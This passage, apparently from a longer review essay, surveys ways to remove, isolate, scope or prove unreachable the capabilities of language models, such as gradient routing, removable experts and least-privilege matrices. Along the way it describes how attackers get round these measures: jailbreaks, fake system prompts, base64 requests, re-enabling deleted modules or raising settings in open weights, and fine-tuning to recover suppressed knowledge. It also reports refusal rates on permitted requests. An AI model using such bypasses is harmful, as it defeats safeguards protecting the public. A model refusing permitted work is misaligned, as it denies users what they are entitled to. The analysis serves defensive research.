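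Cloud and colleagues placed their masks partway through the backward calculation, at the outputs of certain layers. This distorts the gradients of the weights that come before the mask, and the unwanted text can still change some weights that the developer keeps. SGTM computes every gradient normally and discards the unwanted ones at the end.

The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove from a model of 64 million weights. The researchers withheld some of the Spanish labels and measured how much Spanish got into the part they kept:

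leakage = Spanish tokens from which an ordinary model would learn as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens

When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model ended up with as much Spanish ability as an ordinary model would gain from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although all of these are tiny by current standards.

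The researchers then looked for absorption directly by running test stories through a trained model with all the masks off and measuring the gradients relative to the size of the weights. As expected if absorption occurs, Spanish stories mainly affected the set-aside weights, and English stories mainly affected the rest. But the weights outside the set-aside part received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes also matters.

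Spanish is easy to isolate because it has its own vocabulary. In a harder test, the researchers trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and treated biology, 3.7% of the text, as the unwanted subject. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much less training compute an ordinary model would need to match each method's model, so a higher figure means a greater loss of ability.

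| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on culture, geography and history because they spent the freed-up training time on the remaining articles. SGTM removed the most biology and did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but it cost about 5% of the compute on everything else. (The paper also gives this figure as 6%.)

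SGTM resisted relearning about as well as filtering. Restoring the model's biology knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning after SGTM, 350 after strict filtering, 325 after weak filtering, and 50 after RMU. The 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology text, roughly two-thirds of the amount in the original training set. However, the SGTM model regained biology knowledge faster at first than a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general subjects. The researchers think SGTM may have removed some of that knowledge only superficially.

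The same training run could in principle also give trusted users a full version, with the set-aside part intact. But the full version was poor at biology, with a loss of ability equivalent to 85% of the compute, because labelled biology articles could train only a tiny part of the model. When the researchers enlarged that part and let biology articles change some shared weights, the full version's loss fell to 30%. The loss after deletion was 88%, so the public version kept more biology than before. A developer therefore has to trade the full version's quality in biology against how much biology deletion removes from the public version.

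### One module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer, next to the main block of neurons. If x is the input to these blocks, their combined output is

E₀(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

where E₀ is the main block, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if the operator includes that module and 0 otherwise.

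The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Virology text always trained the virology module, but it also trained the shared weights about half the time. Roland and colleagues allowed this because it makes the model better at virology when the module is present. With all the labels available, one GRAM run closely matched five models trained separately on filtered data, and used a fifth of the training compute. The modules also worked when all four were on, although the model had never been trained that way.

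A simpler method, which trains a model without the four subjects and then trains a small add-on for each, did about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. GRAM did better when half the labels were missing. After deletion, it predicted text on the removed subjects only as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for both filtering and the add-ons.

The figure is still 60% for a subject the model is supposed to lack because predicting a virology paper mostly requires knowing English and how scientists write, which the model is meant to keep. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between kept and removed subjects widened with size. Roland and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more from specialist knowledge, which ordinary text can't supply. They did only one training run per method at the two largest sizes, and they don't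 know whether later chat training would preserve the separation.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

All these methods have to start before the model learns the unwanted subject. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method that is meant to move hazardous knowledge within a finished model. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, which divide the neurons in each layer into many blocks called experts. A small router chooses a few experts for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models tested, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token.

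The first stage creates a place for the knowledge. For every expert, the researchers compute

Δ = how often hazardous text uses it − how often ordinary text uses it

In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the highest Δ and weaken the originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while ordinary text updates only the old ones and is processed without the new ones. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text, and no other text, to the new experts.

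In the second stage, they remove the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to a few early layers to suppress what remains. In the third, they put the experts back, fine-tune the whole model on ordinary instructions, and make an authorised version with the new experts and a public version without them.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP's biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%.

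| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts removed | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, then fine-tuned without the experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Public version (fine-tuned with the experts, then cut) | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Authorised version | 81.7 | 78.6 | 76.4 |

The two versions differ greatly, and the public one scored only two to four points lower on MMLU than the original model after the same fine-tuning. It also did far better than ordinary unlearning. When Jin and colleagues applied RMU alone to Qwen3.5 for comparison, the model's score fell to 44.1% and then rose to 78.3% after the same fine-tuning.

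The new experts also affect the model's score more than original experts of the same size. Removing the new experts from Intern-S2 after the first stage lowered its score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79%.

But deleting the experts on its own removed only about a third of Qwen3.5's margin over guessing and a sixth of Gemma 4's. RMU, which only suppresses knowledge, caused the rest of the initial drop. When the researchers fine-tuned the models without the deleted experts, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their scores before RMU. Fine-tuning most likely undid the suppression but did not restore most of what the deletion had removed. In Gemma 4, some of RMU's effect remained.

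This matters for the paper's headline result, the 42.8% for Qwen3.5. The developer gets that figure by fine-tuning with the experts in place, so that they absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise be stored in the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the public version can't do this because it doesn't include the experts, so the 63.0% is probably a better guide to what their further training could do. A determined attacker may do better still, because the fine-tuning used ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed.

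The cybersecurity results look better. The public versions scored 27% to 34% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, compared with 51% to 59% for the original models after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the cut models without the experts raised all three scores to only about 36%.

Putting the experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biosecurity score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Jin and colleagues conclude that the experts store the hazardous knowledge, but the result doesn't quite show this. RMU had scrambled only three early layers, and the experts may let hazardous text bypass the scrambling, which would make knowledge in the other layers usable again. Those layers probably held much of the hazardous knowledge, since the model scored 62.9% without the experts before RMU.

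### No walls inside the model

Nothing separates a model's experts and modules while it runs, and they all share one residual stream. In a program with compartments, by contrast, the processor checks each access to memory. The masks in SGTM and GRAM only control what each part learns during training and don't apply afterward.

Isolating a hazardous capability therefore offers no protection while the part containing it is in use. REX's router chooses experts based on the text, regardless of who wrote it. If a jailbreak gets past the authorised version's refusals, the virology experts will help answer the attacker's question. This resembles the confused deputy problem, in which a program is made to use its privileges for someone who lacks them.

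An attacker who has the weights can switch a disabled module back on. Roland and colleagues found that raising a module's multiplier from 0 to 1 restored its capability to the level of an ordinary model. A virology module left switched off in an open-weight model would be like the disabled WordPress plugin that attackers could still call, so the developer has to delete the module before publishing the model.

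The operator of a hosted service can also leave the virology module out of the computation for every customer who hasn't been verified. The ordinary software that runs the model enforces this boundary, and no prompt can switch the module back on because it takes no part in answering those customers.

Isolation becomes much harder when a skill depends on many parts. Like filtering, isolation can't cleanly separate knowledge that virology and medicine share. Deleting that knowledge makes the public version worse at medicine, and keeping it leaves it available to an attacker. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can ease this trade-off by isolating a narrower set of abilities than a filter could, but they accept that removing one capability may unavoidably harm others.

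In the experiments, removing a capability also harmed related knowledge. SGTM made the Wikipedia model noticeably worse at medicine and chemistry. In the biology tests of REX, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in MMLU scores, although they make up only 15% of the questions. Removing the cybersecurity experts from Gemma 4 before the final fine-tuning lowered its score on school mathematics, a less obviously related subject, from 63.1% to 53.6%. The gap shrank to about two points after fine-tuning, so the remaining parts could largely make up for the loss.

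These experiments mostly isolated subjects that a developer can recognise from their vocabulary or sources. A developer would struggle to label the text that teaches the general problem-solving behind the Zero Energy break-ins, because a model can learn this skill from almost any technical writing.

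## Restricting a deployed model to its task

Harmless skills that a deployment doesn't need, such as the shop assistant's ability to write sonnets, are the closest thing in a language model to ordinary software bloat, but they can still cause trouble. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) mention shopping bots that give coding advice. They also warn that when a model is one step in a longer process, an irrelevant request can cause errors that spread to later steps.

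A developer can restrict a deployed model to its task by making it refuse everything else, or by removing its ability to do anything else. Users may not notice the difference, but it determines which capabilities an attacker can recover.

### A separate copy for each role

The debloating tools for web applications described so far produce one version for all users, so a feature stays if even one user needs it. In *Role Models*, Amin Azad and Nikiforakis (2023) describe DBLTR, a tool that gives each group of users its own version. To find out whether administrators' needs differ, they hired 60 experienced freelancers, 20 each for phpMyAdmin, WordPress and Magento. Each freelancer listed their common tasks, then spent an hour doing them with full administrator rights while a profiler recorded which code ran.

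Nearly all the phpMyAdmin users created databases and ran queries, but only a few exported anything other than an SQL file. Some of the WordPress users customised themes and installed plugins, while others worked on posts.

DBLTR compares users by the files, classes and functions that their work involved:

distance = 1 − (items both users needed / items either user needed)

It groups users who are close together and stops adding groups when another split would remove little more code. This gave six roles for phpMyAdmin and seven each for WordPress and Magento. Each role gets a copy of the application that keeps only the functions that at least one member used. After users log in, a server in front of the copies sends them to the right one.

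Amin Azad and Nikiforakis then located 50 known vulnerabilities in the source code, including ones that developers had already fixed, and counted how many of the affected functions each version still contained.

| Application | Original | One version for everybody | Median role | Best-protected role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phpMyAdmin | 20 | 9 | 5.5 | 5 |
| WordPress | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Magento | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

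(The paper's text gives 4 for the median WordPress role, but its chart shows 5.)

WordPress gained the most, although ordinary debloating had done little for it. Much of the code the site required was needed by only some of its administrators.

The export feature in phpMyAdmin once had a flaw that let attackers run PHP files on the server. Most administrators export databases, so a single version for everyone has to keep the feature. But the four people in one role never used it, so their copy omits its code. An attacker who steals one of their passwords can't exploit the export code, even if the application's permission checks fail.

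It is less clear how often debloating breaks features that users need. Amin Azad and Nikiforakis left out one user at a time, debloated the application for the other 19, and checked whether the files the missing user needed remained. For phpMyAdmin and WordPress, 60% to 70% of users lost nothing, and no user of any of the three applications lost as much as 5% of the files they needed. But this test used the version shared by all roles, which is larger than any single role's copy. An hour of recorded work is also weak evidence of what someone will need next month.

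Developers can similarly divide language models by role. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which gives each access level its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained without changing the base model's weights. A user without clearance for an adapter gets a model that lacks anything found only in that adapter. All users still share the base model, so its unneeded capabilities, such as writing sonnets, remain.

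*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for all users. It adds a subtle signal to each query that depends on the user, and trains the model to produce sensitive information only when the signal shows that the user is authorised. The paper reports better resistance to jailbreaks, but the model still contains the sensitive information and is only trained to refuse it to unauthorised users. *Permit* (2026) notes that many other access rules operate outside the model, for instance by filtering the documents the model retrieves.

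### Training a model to refuse other tasks

Yunis and colleagues call restricting a model to its purpose "scoping". They took ten kinds of request, including judging the sentiment of a review, summarising news, working out what a described function returns, and solving school maths problems. In each experiment they chose some for the model to accept and others for it to reject, usually with 2,048 training examples of each. They left the rest out of training to see whether the model would refuse those too.

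They compared six methods:

- A system prompt, an instruction the operator places before every conversation, told the model to answer only certain kinds of request. All the other methods included this prompt too.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give correct answers to accept tasks and "I cannot answer that" to the rest.
- DPO used the same two responses as preferred and rejected answers, and swapped them for reject tasks.
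- Circuit breakers scrambled the model's activations on reject tasks.
- A combined method applied fine-tuning and then circuit breakers.
- A probe, a small classifier that reads activations from every layer, decided whether to let an unchanged model answer.

The table shows results for two restricted versions of Mistral 7B. The text version was trained to accept six kinds of language task and refuse function and maths problems, and the maths version was trained to do the reverse. The unseen requests were quiz questions and general requests, such as one for a recipe.

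| Method | Text version: permitted requests refused | Text version: unseen requests refused | Maths version: permitted requests refused | Maths version: unseen requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
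| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

With every method that involved training, the model refused at least 95% of requests for the kinds of forbidden task used in training, so a developer who tested only those would think the problem solved. Fine-tuning did badly on other kinds of forbidden task. In the text version, the fine-tuned model refused fewer of these unseen requests than the model given only a prompt, perhaps because training on just two kinds of forbidden task taught it to refuse those two and answer everything else. In the maths version, the model was trained on six kinds and refused more. This fits the study's other experiments, in which fine-tuning worked much better as the forbidden tasks used in training became more varied.

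Some of the text version's failures may be less serious than they look. A general request can resemble a permitted task, such as writing the end of a story, so it isn't always clear that the model should refuse.

Yunis and colleagues also tried seven attacks that need only black-box access. In one, the user's message contained a fake system prompt permitting the forbidden task. In another, the user got an answer to a permitted request before making the forbidden one. The most elaborate used a second language model to keep rewriting a request until it worked. The system prompt and fine-tuning resisted the attacks poorly, and DPO had many failures. Circuit breakers did better, whether or not the model was fine-tuned first. The probe also resisted the attacks well but tended to refuse permitted requests. Yunis and colleagues judge that none of the methods was "even close to perfect".

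The paper plausibly attributes the difference to where each method changed the model's activations. Fine-tuning and DPO changed them mainly at the last few tokens of a prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout, which leaves an attacker fewer ways around the restriction.

An attack can avoid a refusal without getting the model to do the task. Requests encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, seemed to get past every method because the models didn't refuse them, but the replies were usually either a generic phrase such as "Hello world!" or invalid code.

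All six methods leave the ability in the model. Fine-tuning and DPO teach the model to refuse, the probe blocks the ability from outside, and circuit breakers make the model produce incoherent text. When asked for a letter to its younger self, the version with circuit breakers kept repeating "words" and "TV". Tampering attacks on other models with circuit breakers have recovered most of what the method hid, even though such output looks more like inability than a polite refusal does.

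Prompts alone remain an unreliable way to restrict a model to its task. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models assigned a specific purpose decline requests outside it. Even the strongest fell far short, though adding reminders to the prompt helped substantially. *Steering to Say No* (2026) adds a refusal vector to the activations of models that read images as well as text. In 41 of 48 settings, models refused more out-of-scope questions with this method than with fine-tuning, but a model can answer them again as soon as the operator stops adding the vector.

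### Passive scoping

Training a model to refuse requires examples of what it should refuse, and the results on unseen tasks show how much the outcome depends on those examples. Hernandez's 2025 MIT thesis, *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, proposes that developers instead specify which capabilities the model should keep and restrict everything else by default. They then don't have to predict every dangerous skill or attack.

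The idea of restricting a model to its task comes from the principle of least privilege, a rule in computer security that gives each user or program only the access it needs. A firewall built on this principle blocks all traffic except the kinds its owner has allowed, so it can also stop attacks that nobody had thought of.

Hernandez's method uses filters based on sparse autoencoders. One such filter keeps the features that occur in text about the permitted task and removes the rest from the model's activations. In a refund assistant, it would keep the features for prices and delivery dates and remove those for viral proteins, even if nobody had listed virology as a danger.

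Hernandez found that the filters made models safer than prompts or LoRA fine-tuning did, but concluded that they could still be improved. While a filter is running, later layers don't receive the features it drops, so the model may actually be unable to do some tasks. But the original weights are still there, so removing the filter restores all of the model's capabilities.

In *Scoping LLMs* (2025), Delcourt, Baek and colleagues tried to restrict two small Llama 3.2 models to the science and maths questions in MMLU. They compared weakening the unwanted abilities with blocking their use. To weaken them, they set a random 10% of the weights to zero and fine-tuned the model so that one group of neurons would stay inactive on text from outside the permitted field. In the smaller model, this lowered accuracy on other subjects by a little over 5% and on science by less than 1%.

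For the second approach, a simple classifier read the model's activations and replaced the answer with a refusal if the question didn't seem scientific. Accuracy on other subjects fell to 5% or less. Blocking answers had a far greater effect than trying to weaken the ability, but it also lowered science accuracy by 6.5% in the larger model and 18% in the smaller one. The classifier was trained on both scientific and non-scientific questions from the same exam, so this was not quite passive scoping. The experiment included no attacks.

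*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) comes closer to refusing by default, because its detector learns only from text in the permitted field. The detector records how features in one layer tend to lead to features in the next, and flags a request when the pattern looks unfamiliar. The method leaves the language model unchanged, so it too works by refusing requests.

### Nested Least-Privilege Networks

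Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply least privilege to what a model can compute. Much of a transformer's work consists of multiplying vectors by large tables of weights called matrices. A Nested Least-Privilege Network replaces some of these matrices with a sum that the operator can cut short:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, whose outputs are all multiples of that column. The setting g is the number of terms used in the sum. When g is at its maximum, the sum closely matches the original matrix, and lowering g shrinks the set of possible outputs.

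For example, a matrix W(2) can be the sum of two terms. In the first, b₁ is (2, 2) and a₁ is (1, 1), which gives rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). In the second, b₂ and a₂ are both (1, −1), which gives rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). W(2) therefore has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3).

| Input | Output with g = 1 | Output with g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
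| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

With g set to 1, the two output numbers are always equal, so no input can make this matrix produce (3, 1). The matrix also gives the same output for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which harms any task that depends on telling them apart but not a task that needs only the sum of the two input numbers. In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the original vector past this step, so later layers may still be able to distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1).

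Simply cutting down the matrices of an ordinary model ruins its performance. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the terms, reducing the model's errors at every training step both at the full setting and at a randomly chosen lower one. This keeps the low settings usable, but it also trains the model to be as capable as possible at those settings, which is undesirable if the developer wants to remove a particular skill.

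The method was tested on true-or-false puzzles about whether brackets are balanced, which of two strings is longer, and whether one string contains another. The lowest setting used a sixteenth of the terms.

| Model and puzzle | Accuracy at the full setting | Accuracy at the lowest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, brackets | 99% | 87% |
| Pythia-1B, length | 99% | 96% |
| Pythia-1B, contained string | 100% | 76% |
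| Qwen2.5-0.5B, brackets | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, length | 99% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, contained string | 100% | 78% |

Accuracy fell most on the hardest puzzles and often held up on the easy ones. Rauba and colleagues use this difference to give each request the lowest g it needs. Their system starts at the lowest g and raises it whenever the model is too uncertain of its answer. On the contained-string puzzle, Pythia-1B got 89% right using an average of 291 of the 2,048 terms.

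This saves capacity but doesn't control access. The system raises g when a question is hard, so it would do so for a hard question about making a pathogen as readily as for one about vaccines. Rauba and colleagues say that the choice of g could also depend on the user's role or the level of risk, but their experiments used only the prompt. For security, the operator needs a limit on g that no request can raise.

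A more selective version lowers g only in certain layers. Rauba and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-0.5B for combinations of cuts that reduced its MMLU accuracy in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, with a heavy penalty if any other subject dropped by more than one percentage point. They found many such combinations. However, they compared only five science and computing subjects, and a lower exam score is weak evidence that the knowledge is inaccessible.

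Rauba and colleagues ran a separate test on Pythia-1B with the bracket puzzles. When a prompt told the model to refuse and write a poem about the moon instead, its accuracy fell to about chance. At high settings, a probe could still read the correct answer from the last layer, but with 64 terms or fewer, the probe failed too. They conclude that a low setting removes the capacity rather than just hiding the answer.

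This is better evidence of inability than any refusal rate, at least while the model runs at that setting. But the test covered only one simple puzzle, with g lowered throughout the model, and didn't cover the selective cuts to chemistry. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since Li and colleagues' probe found almost nothing after RMU, yet later attacks recovered much of the knowledge.

Rauba and colleagues are inconsistent about how much the method guarantees. They write that repeated queries can't recover a suppressed capability unless the operator raises g, but they also warn that adaptive prompts or further fine-tuning may recover it. The warning seems closer to the truth. The mathematics guarantees that some outputs of a matrix are impossible, but nobody knows exactly which skills depend on those outputs. A model may be able to do the same task another way, and a clever prompt may get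 it to do so.

### Reversible and permanent restrictions

*No More, No Less* presents reversibility as an advantage, which it is for a hosted service. As with removable modules, one model can serve both verified and unverified customers. If a restriction breaks something customers need, the operator can relax it at once.

Someone who holds the weights can also raise g, because it is a number in the software that runs the model and the terms beyond it are still in the downloaded file. In the small example, an attacker changes g from 1 to 2 and gets the full matrix back without any training or knowledge of what was suppressed. Classifiers, feature filters and steering vectors are even easier to bypass, because the attacker can run the model without them. Yunis and colleagues trained their refusals as LoRA adapters, which an attacker can also leave out if the developer supplies them as a separate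 file.

To make the restriction permanent, the developer has to publish only the first g terms. Nobody can work out the missing rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) from a matrix whose rows are both (2, 2), because countless other second terms would fit equally well. An attacker would have to retrain the model. *FineScope* (2025) takes a related approach, using a sparse autoencoder to select examples from one field and then using those examples to prune and fine-tune a smaller model for that field. The pruned parts are gone from that copy, but the method aims to keep the chosen skill, so a developer would still have to test whether the other skills had disappeared.

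A permanent restriction is useful mainly when the developer never releases the full model. Pythia, Qwen and Mistral 7B are open-weight models, so an attacker who wants the missing abilities can download the unrestricted version.

None of this matters much to the shop, because its customers can't access the weights and anybody who wants a sonnet can get one from another chatbot. A refusal that usually works may be good enough, since a failure would waste some computing time and perhaps embarrass the shop. Making a model unable to do something, rather than having it refuse, is worth the effort when a single failure could do serious harm.

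### Assistants with no fixed task

All these methods need a description of the task, which a general-purpose assistant doesn't have. Its users ask about subjects as different as tax and poetry, so a developer who tried to list everything worth keeping would keep almost everything, and passive scoping would remove very little. The developer would have to go back to naming the few subjects that the assistant should not help with, which is the approach that passive scoping was meant to replace.

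Restricting capabilities by user role is a partial solution. OpenAI already gives verified security professionals more permissive models and flagged users a more restrictive one. A developer could go further and leave virology out of the computation for accounts that have never needed it, much as DBLTR removes the export feature for people who never export. But an administrator's job changes slowly, while someone who has never asked an assistant about viruses may do so on the day a relative falls ill. DBLTR's safest way to handle a new user is to provide the full application and watch what they use. Doing the same with a model's dangerous capabilities would give a newly registered attacker full access to them.

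The assistant could also set a narrower scope for each conversation, but it would have to infer that scope from what the user writes, and an attacker can easily lie about their purpose. The restriction is more dependable when someone other than the user sets it, such as an employer who limits an assistant to the company's accounts before staff start using it. Restriction therefore mainly benefits businesses that build narrow products on a general model. A general assistant benefits mostly from restrictions on a few dangerous subjects that most users never need.

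## Reachability: which capabilities an attacker can get to

Reachability analysis tries to establish which parts of a system an attacker can use. Unlike removing, isolating or restricting a capability, it does not change the model. Engineers can sometimes show that an attacker cannot reach a particular function in a program. If a developer could likewise show that no customer can reach a model's knowledge of virology, that knowledge could safely stay in the weights.

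### Following calls through a program

The analysis starts from a program's entry points, the functions that a user or another program can call directly. If E is the set of entry points, a tool computes

R₀ = E

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ plus every function that some function in Rₙ can call

and stops when a round adds nothing new. Suppose an email program has one entry point, `receive`. It calls `show_attachment`, which calls `decode_png` and `decode_old`. The set grows from one function to two and then to four, and the next round adds nothing. A flaw in `decode_old` needs a patch quickly. If the flaw is in `send_fax`, which nothing in the set calls, the patch can wait.

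Working out what a function can call is often the hard part. In Java, for example, the instruction `shape.area()` runs different code depending on whether the shape is a circle or a square. A cautious tool assumes the shape could be any kind the program defines. It therefore includes some calls that never happen, but is less likely to miss one that does. An analysis is sound if it never labels a function unreachable when some input can reach it, though it can still produce many false alarms.

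Even a rough reachability analysis can save a lot of work. Vulnerability scanners usually compare a list of a program's libraries, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), with a database of known flaws. They flag every library whose version matches, whether or not the program uses the flawed part. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2026) checked 113 alerts by hand, from 16 projects in four programming languages, and confirmed only nine. In one project, the scanners flagged ten flaws in a large Ruby library. Nearly all concerned attacks through web requests, but the project never loaded the modules that handle web requests. Checking whether each project called the flawed functions reduced the 113 alerts to 42, which still included all nine real ones.

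Automating this check requires knowing which function each flaw is in, and most vulnerability databases don't list the function in a form that a program can read, though the database for the programming language Go does. Zhou and colleagues ran an automatic analysis on 12 popular Go projects and found that only 31 of 121 flagged vulnerabilities were reachable, a reduction of 74.4%. For the monitoring tool Prometheus, the reduction was 90%. The other alerts are false alarms only if the tool missed no calls, and Zhou and colleagues did not cover programs that load code or work out a function's name while running.

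### From a path to an exploit

A path in a call graph may be impossible to follow in practice, for instance if it depends on two conditions that are never true together. *FIKA* (Gamage, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for proof that the code can run. It lists the places where a Java project calls a library, then runs the project's own tests to see which of these calls happen. For each remaining call, a language model reads the code along the shortest path and writes a small program to trigger the call. FIKA runs that program, checks whether the call happened, and gives the language model up to five attempts.

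In eight projects, the existing tests triggered 1,754 of 3,219 library calls, and FIKA triggered 609 of the other 1,465. The team also tried FIKA on 58 cases in which a project had a call path to a library with a known vulnerability. Existing tests covered 14 of these. FIKA produced a working example for 43 of the other 44, while Jazzer, a tool that automatically searches for suitable inputs, did so for 36 in the same time.

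These examples are limited evidence of what an attacker can reach. In 43 of the 58 cases, the team had no rule identifying the flawed function, so it looked for a call to any function in the library. The generated programs can also call any public function with any values, while an attacker can send only what the application accepts. FIKA's failure on 856 calls doesn't show that those calls are impossible either. One of them, in the web framework Jooby, requires an empty internal cache and a correctly prepared environment, which the language model failed to set up.

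*SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A library's flaw endangers an application only if an attacker controls a path from the application's attack surface to the flawed code and the program can enter a state that triggers the flaw. The web server nginx 1.4.7 met both conditions for Heartbleed because it used a vulnerable version of OpenSSL by default and anyone could send it a malformed heartbeat.

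The database MongoDB 8.2.6 does not meet these conditions for a flaw in Brotli, a compression library. MongoDB includes a vulnerable version of Brotli, and a call graph contains a path to the flawed code. But the default setting for compressing network messages lists three other compressors, so an attacker can't make MongoDB run Brotli on a message, and the flaw is not exploitable. An engineer would have to reconsider that verdict if this line in the configuration file changed, as with Knight Capital's Power Peg.

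Barsch and colleagues had AI agents judge 54 such cases. Agents working alone achieved 56% to 67% balanced accuracy, which gives each class of case equal weight. The best result, 82%, came from an agent whose claims a panel of other agents checked against a record of its actions. The agents had particular trouble clearing applications whose libraries had no known flaw, and often reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist.

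They also write that proving non-exploitability is "considered an unsolvable problem in security", and they settle for documented evidence instead. Part of the difficulty is mathematical, since no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether a given line will ever run. A sound tool handles this by labeling code as possibly reachable whenever it can't rule out a path to it. Its "unreachable" labels are reliable, provided its model of the program is complete.

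### What a prompt can reach

A language model's entry point is the prompt, but a call graph of the model would be almost useless. A standard transformer runs every layer on every token, so all prompts run the same code, and a sound analysis of the call graph would have to mark every capability as possibly reachable. Researchers have instead studied which outputs and internal states a prompt can produce.

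Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrow the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a desired state. Let x₀ be some text that the attacker can't change, and let u be a prompt placed before it. The reachable output set is

R(x₀, k) = every output y that the model gives for u followed by x₀, for some u of at most k tokens

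assuming that the model always chooses its most likely next token. To estimate this set, the team took short passages from Wikipedia, picked a single token as the target, and searched for up to ten control tokens that would make the model produce it.

In all three models tested, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the word that actually came next in the article. For the 75 tokens the model considered most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When the team drew targets evenly from the most likely token to the least likely, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. But some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four control tokens or fewer. For the targets that the search reached, the number of control tokens needed was only weakly related to how unlikely the target had been.

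A low probability is therefore poor evidence that an output is out of reach. This matters for gradient ascent and NPO because both work by lowering probabilities. The 54% of targets that the search missed may also be reachable, since a search can only give a lower bound on how many targets are reachable.

Reachable outputs also overstate what a model can do. The definition allows the prompt to contain the target, and making a model repeat a virus's name doesn't show that it knows any virology. Demonstrating a capability requires the model to produce many tokens that fit the question, and these experiments controlled only one token.

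Bhargava and colleagues did prove that some outputs are unreachable, though only for a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. They take what the layer would produce from the fixed text alone and measure the part at right angles to the desired output. Call its length at some token position d. Each control token can cancel at most a certain amount, γ, which depends on the weights, the fixed text and the size of the token vectors. The desired output is unreachable with k control tokens if

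d > kγ

If d is 12 and γ is 3, no prompt of up to three tokens can produce the output. With four or more tokens, the bound no longer rules it out. Engineers want this kind of sound guarantee, but it covers only one of the model's dozens of layers, and it weakens with each token the attacker adds.

The earlier paper *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) reached a gloomier conclusion. It argues that a prompt can bring a well-trained model to any meaning, defined as a set of sentences that count as equivalent, although possibly with a small probability. It adds that a developer can design the sampling of tokens to steer away from undesirable regions. The argument relies on assumptions about what counts as well trained, and Bhargava and colleagues object that it considers only meaningful sentences. Attackers can also type gibberish, and automatic searches for jailbreaks often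 produce it.

### The theorem on steered activations

Steering can restore suppressed knowledge by changing a model's activations directly, which a subscriber to a hosted service can't do. But prompts change the activations too, so some prompt might produce the same state as a steering vector.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that there is almost surely no prompt that produces the same residual stream state as steering. The mapping from prompts to residual stream states would be surjective if every possible state had some prompt that leads to it.

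The theorem assumes that the developer drew the model's initial weights at random from a continuous distribution and trained it for a finite number of steps. It also assumes that the network uses only real-analytic functions, which are a type of smooth function. For a steering vector computed as a difference of means, the two groups of prompts must each contain at least two prompts and vary in length and wording. Ordinary models and steering vectors mostly satisfy these conditions.

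Write θ for the weights, h̃ for the steered state on one prompt, and h′ for the unsteered state on another. Both states depend on θ, so the proof looks at

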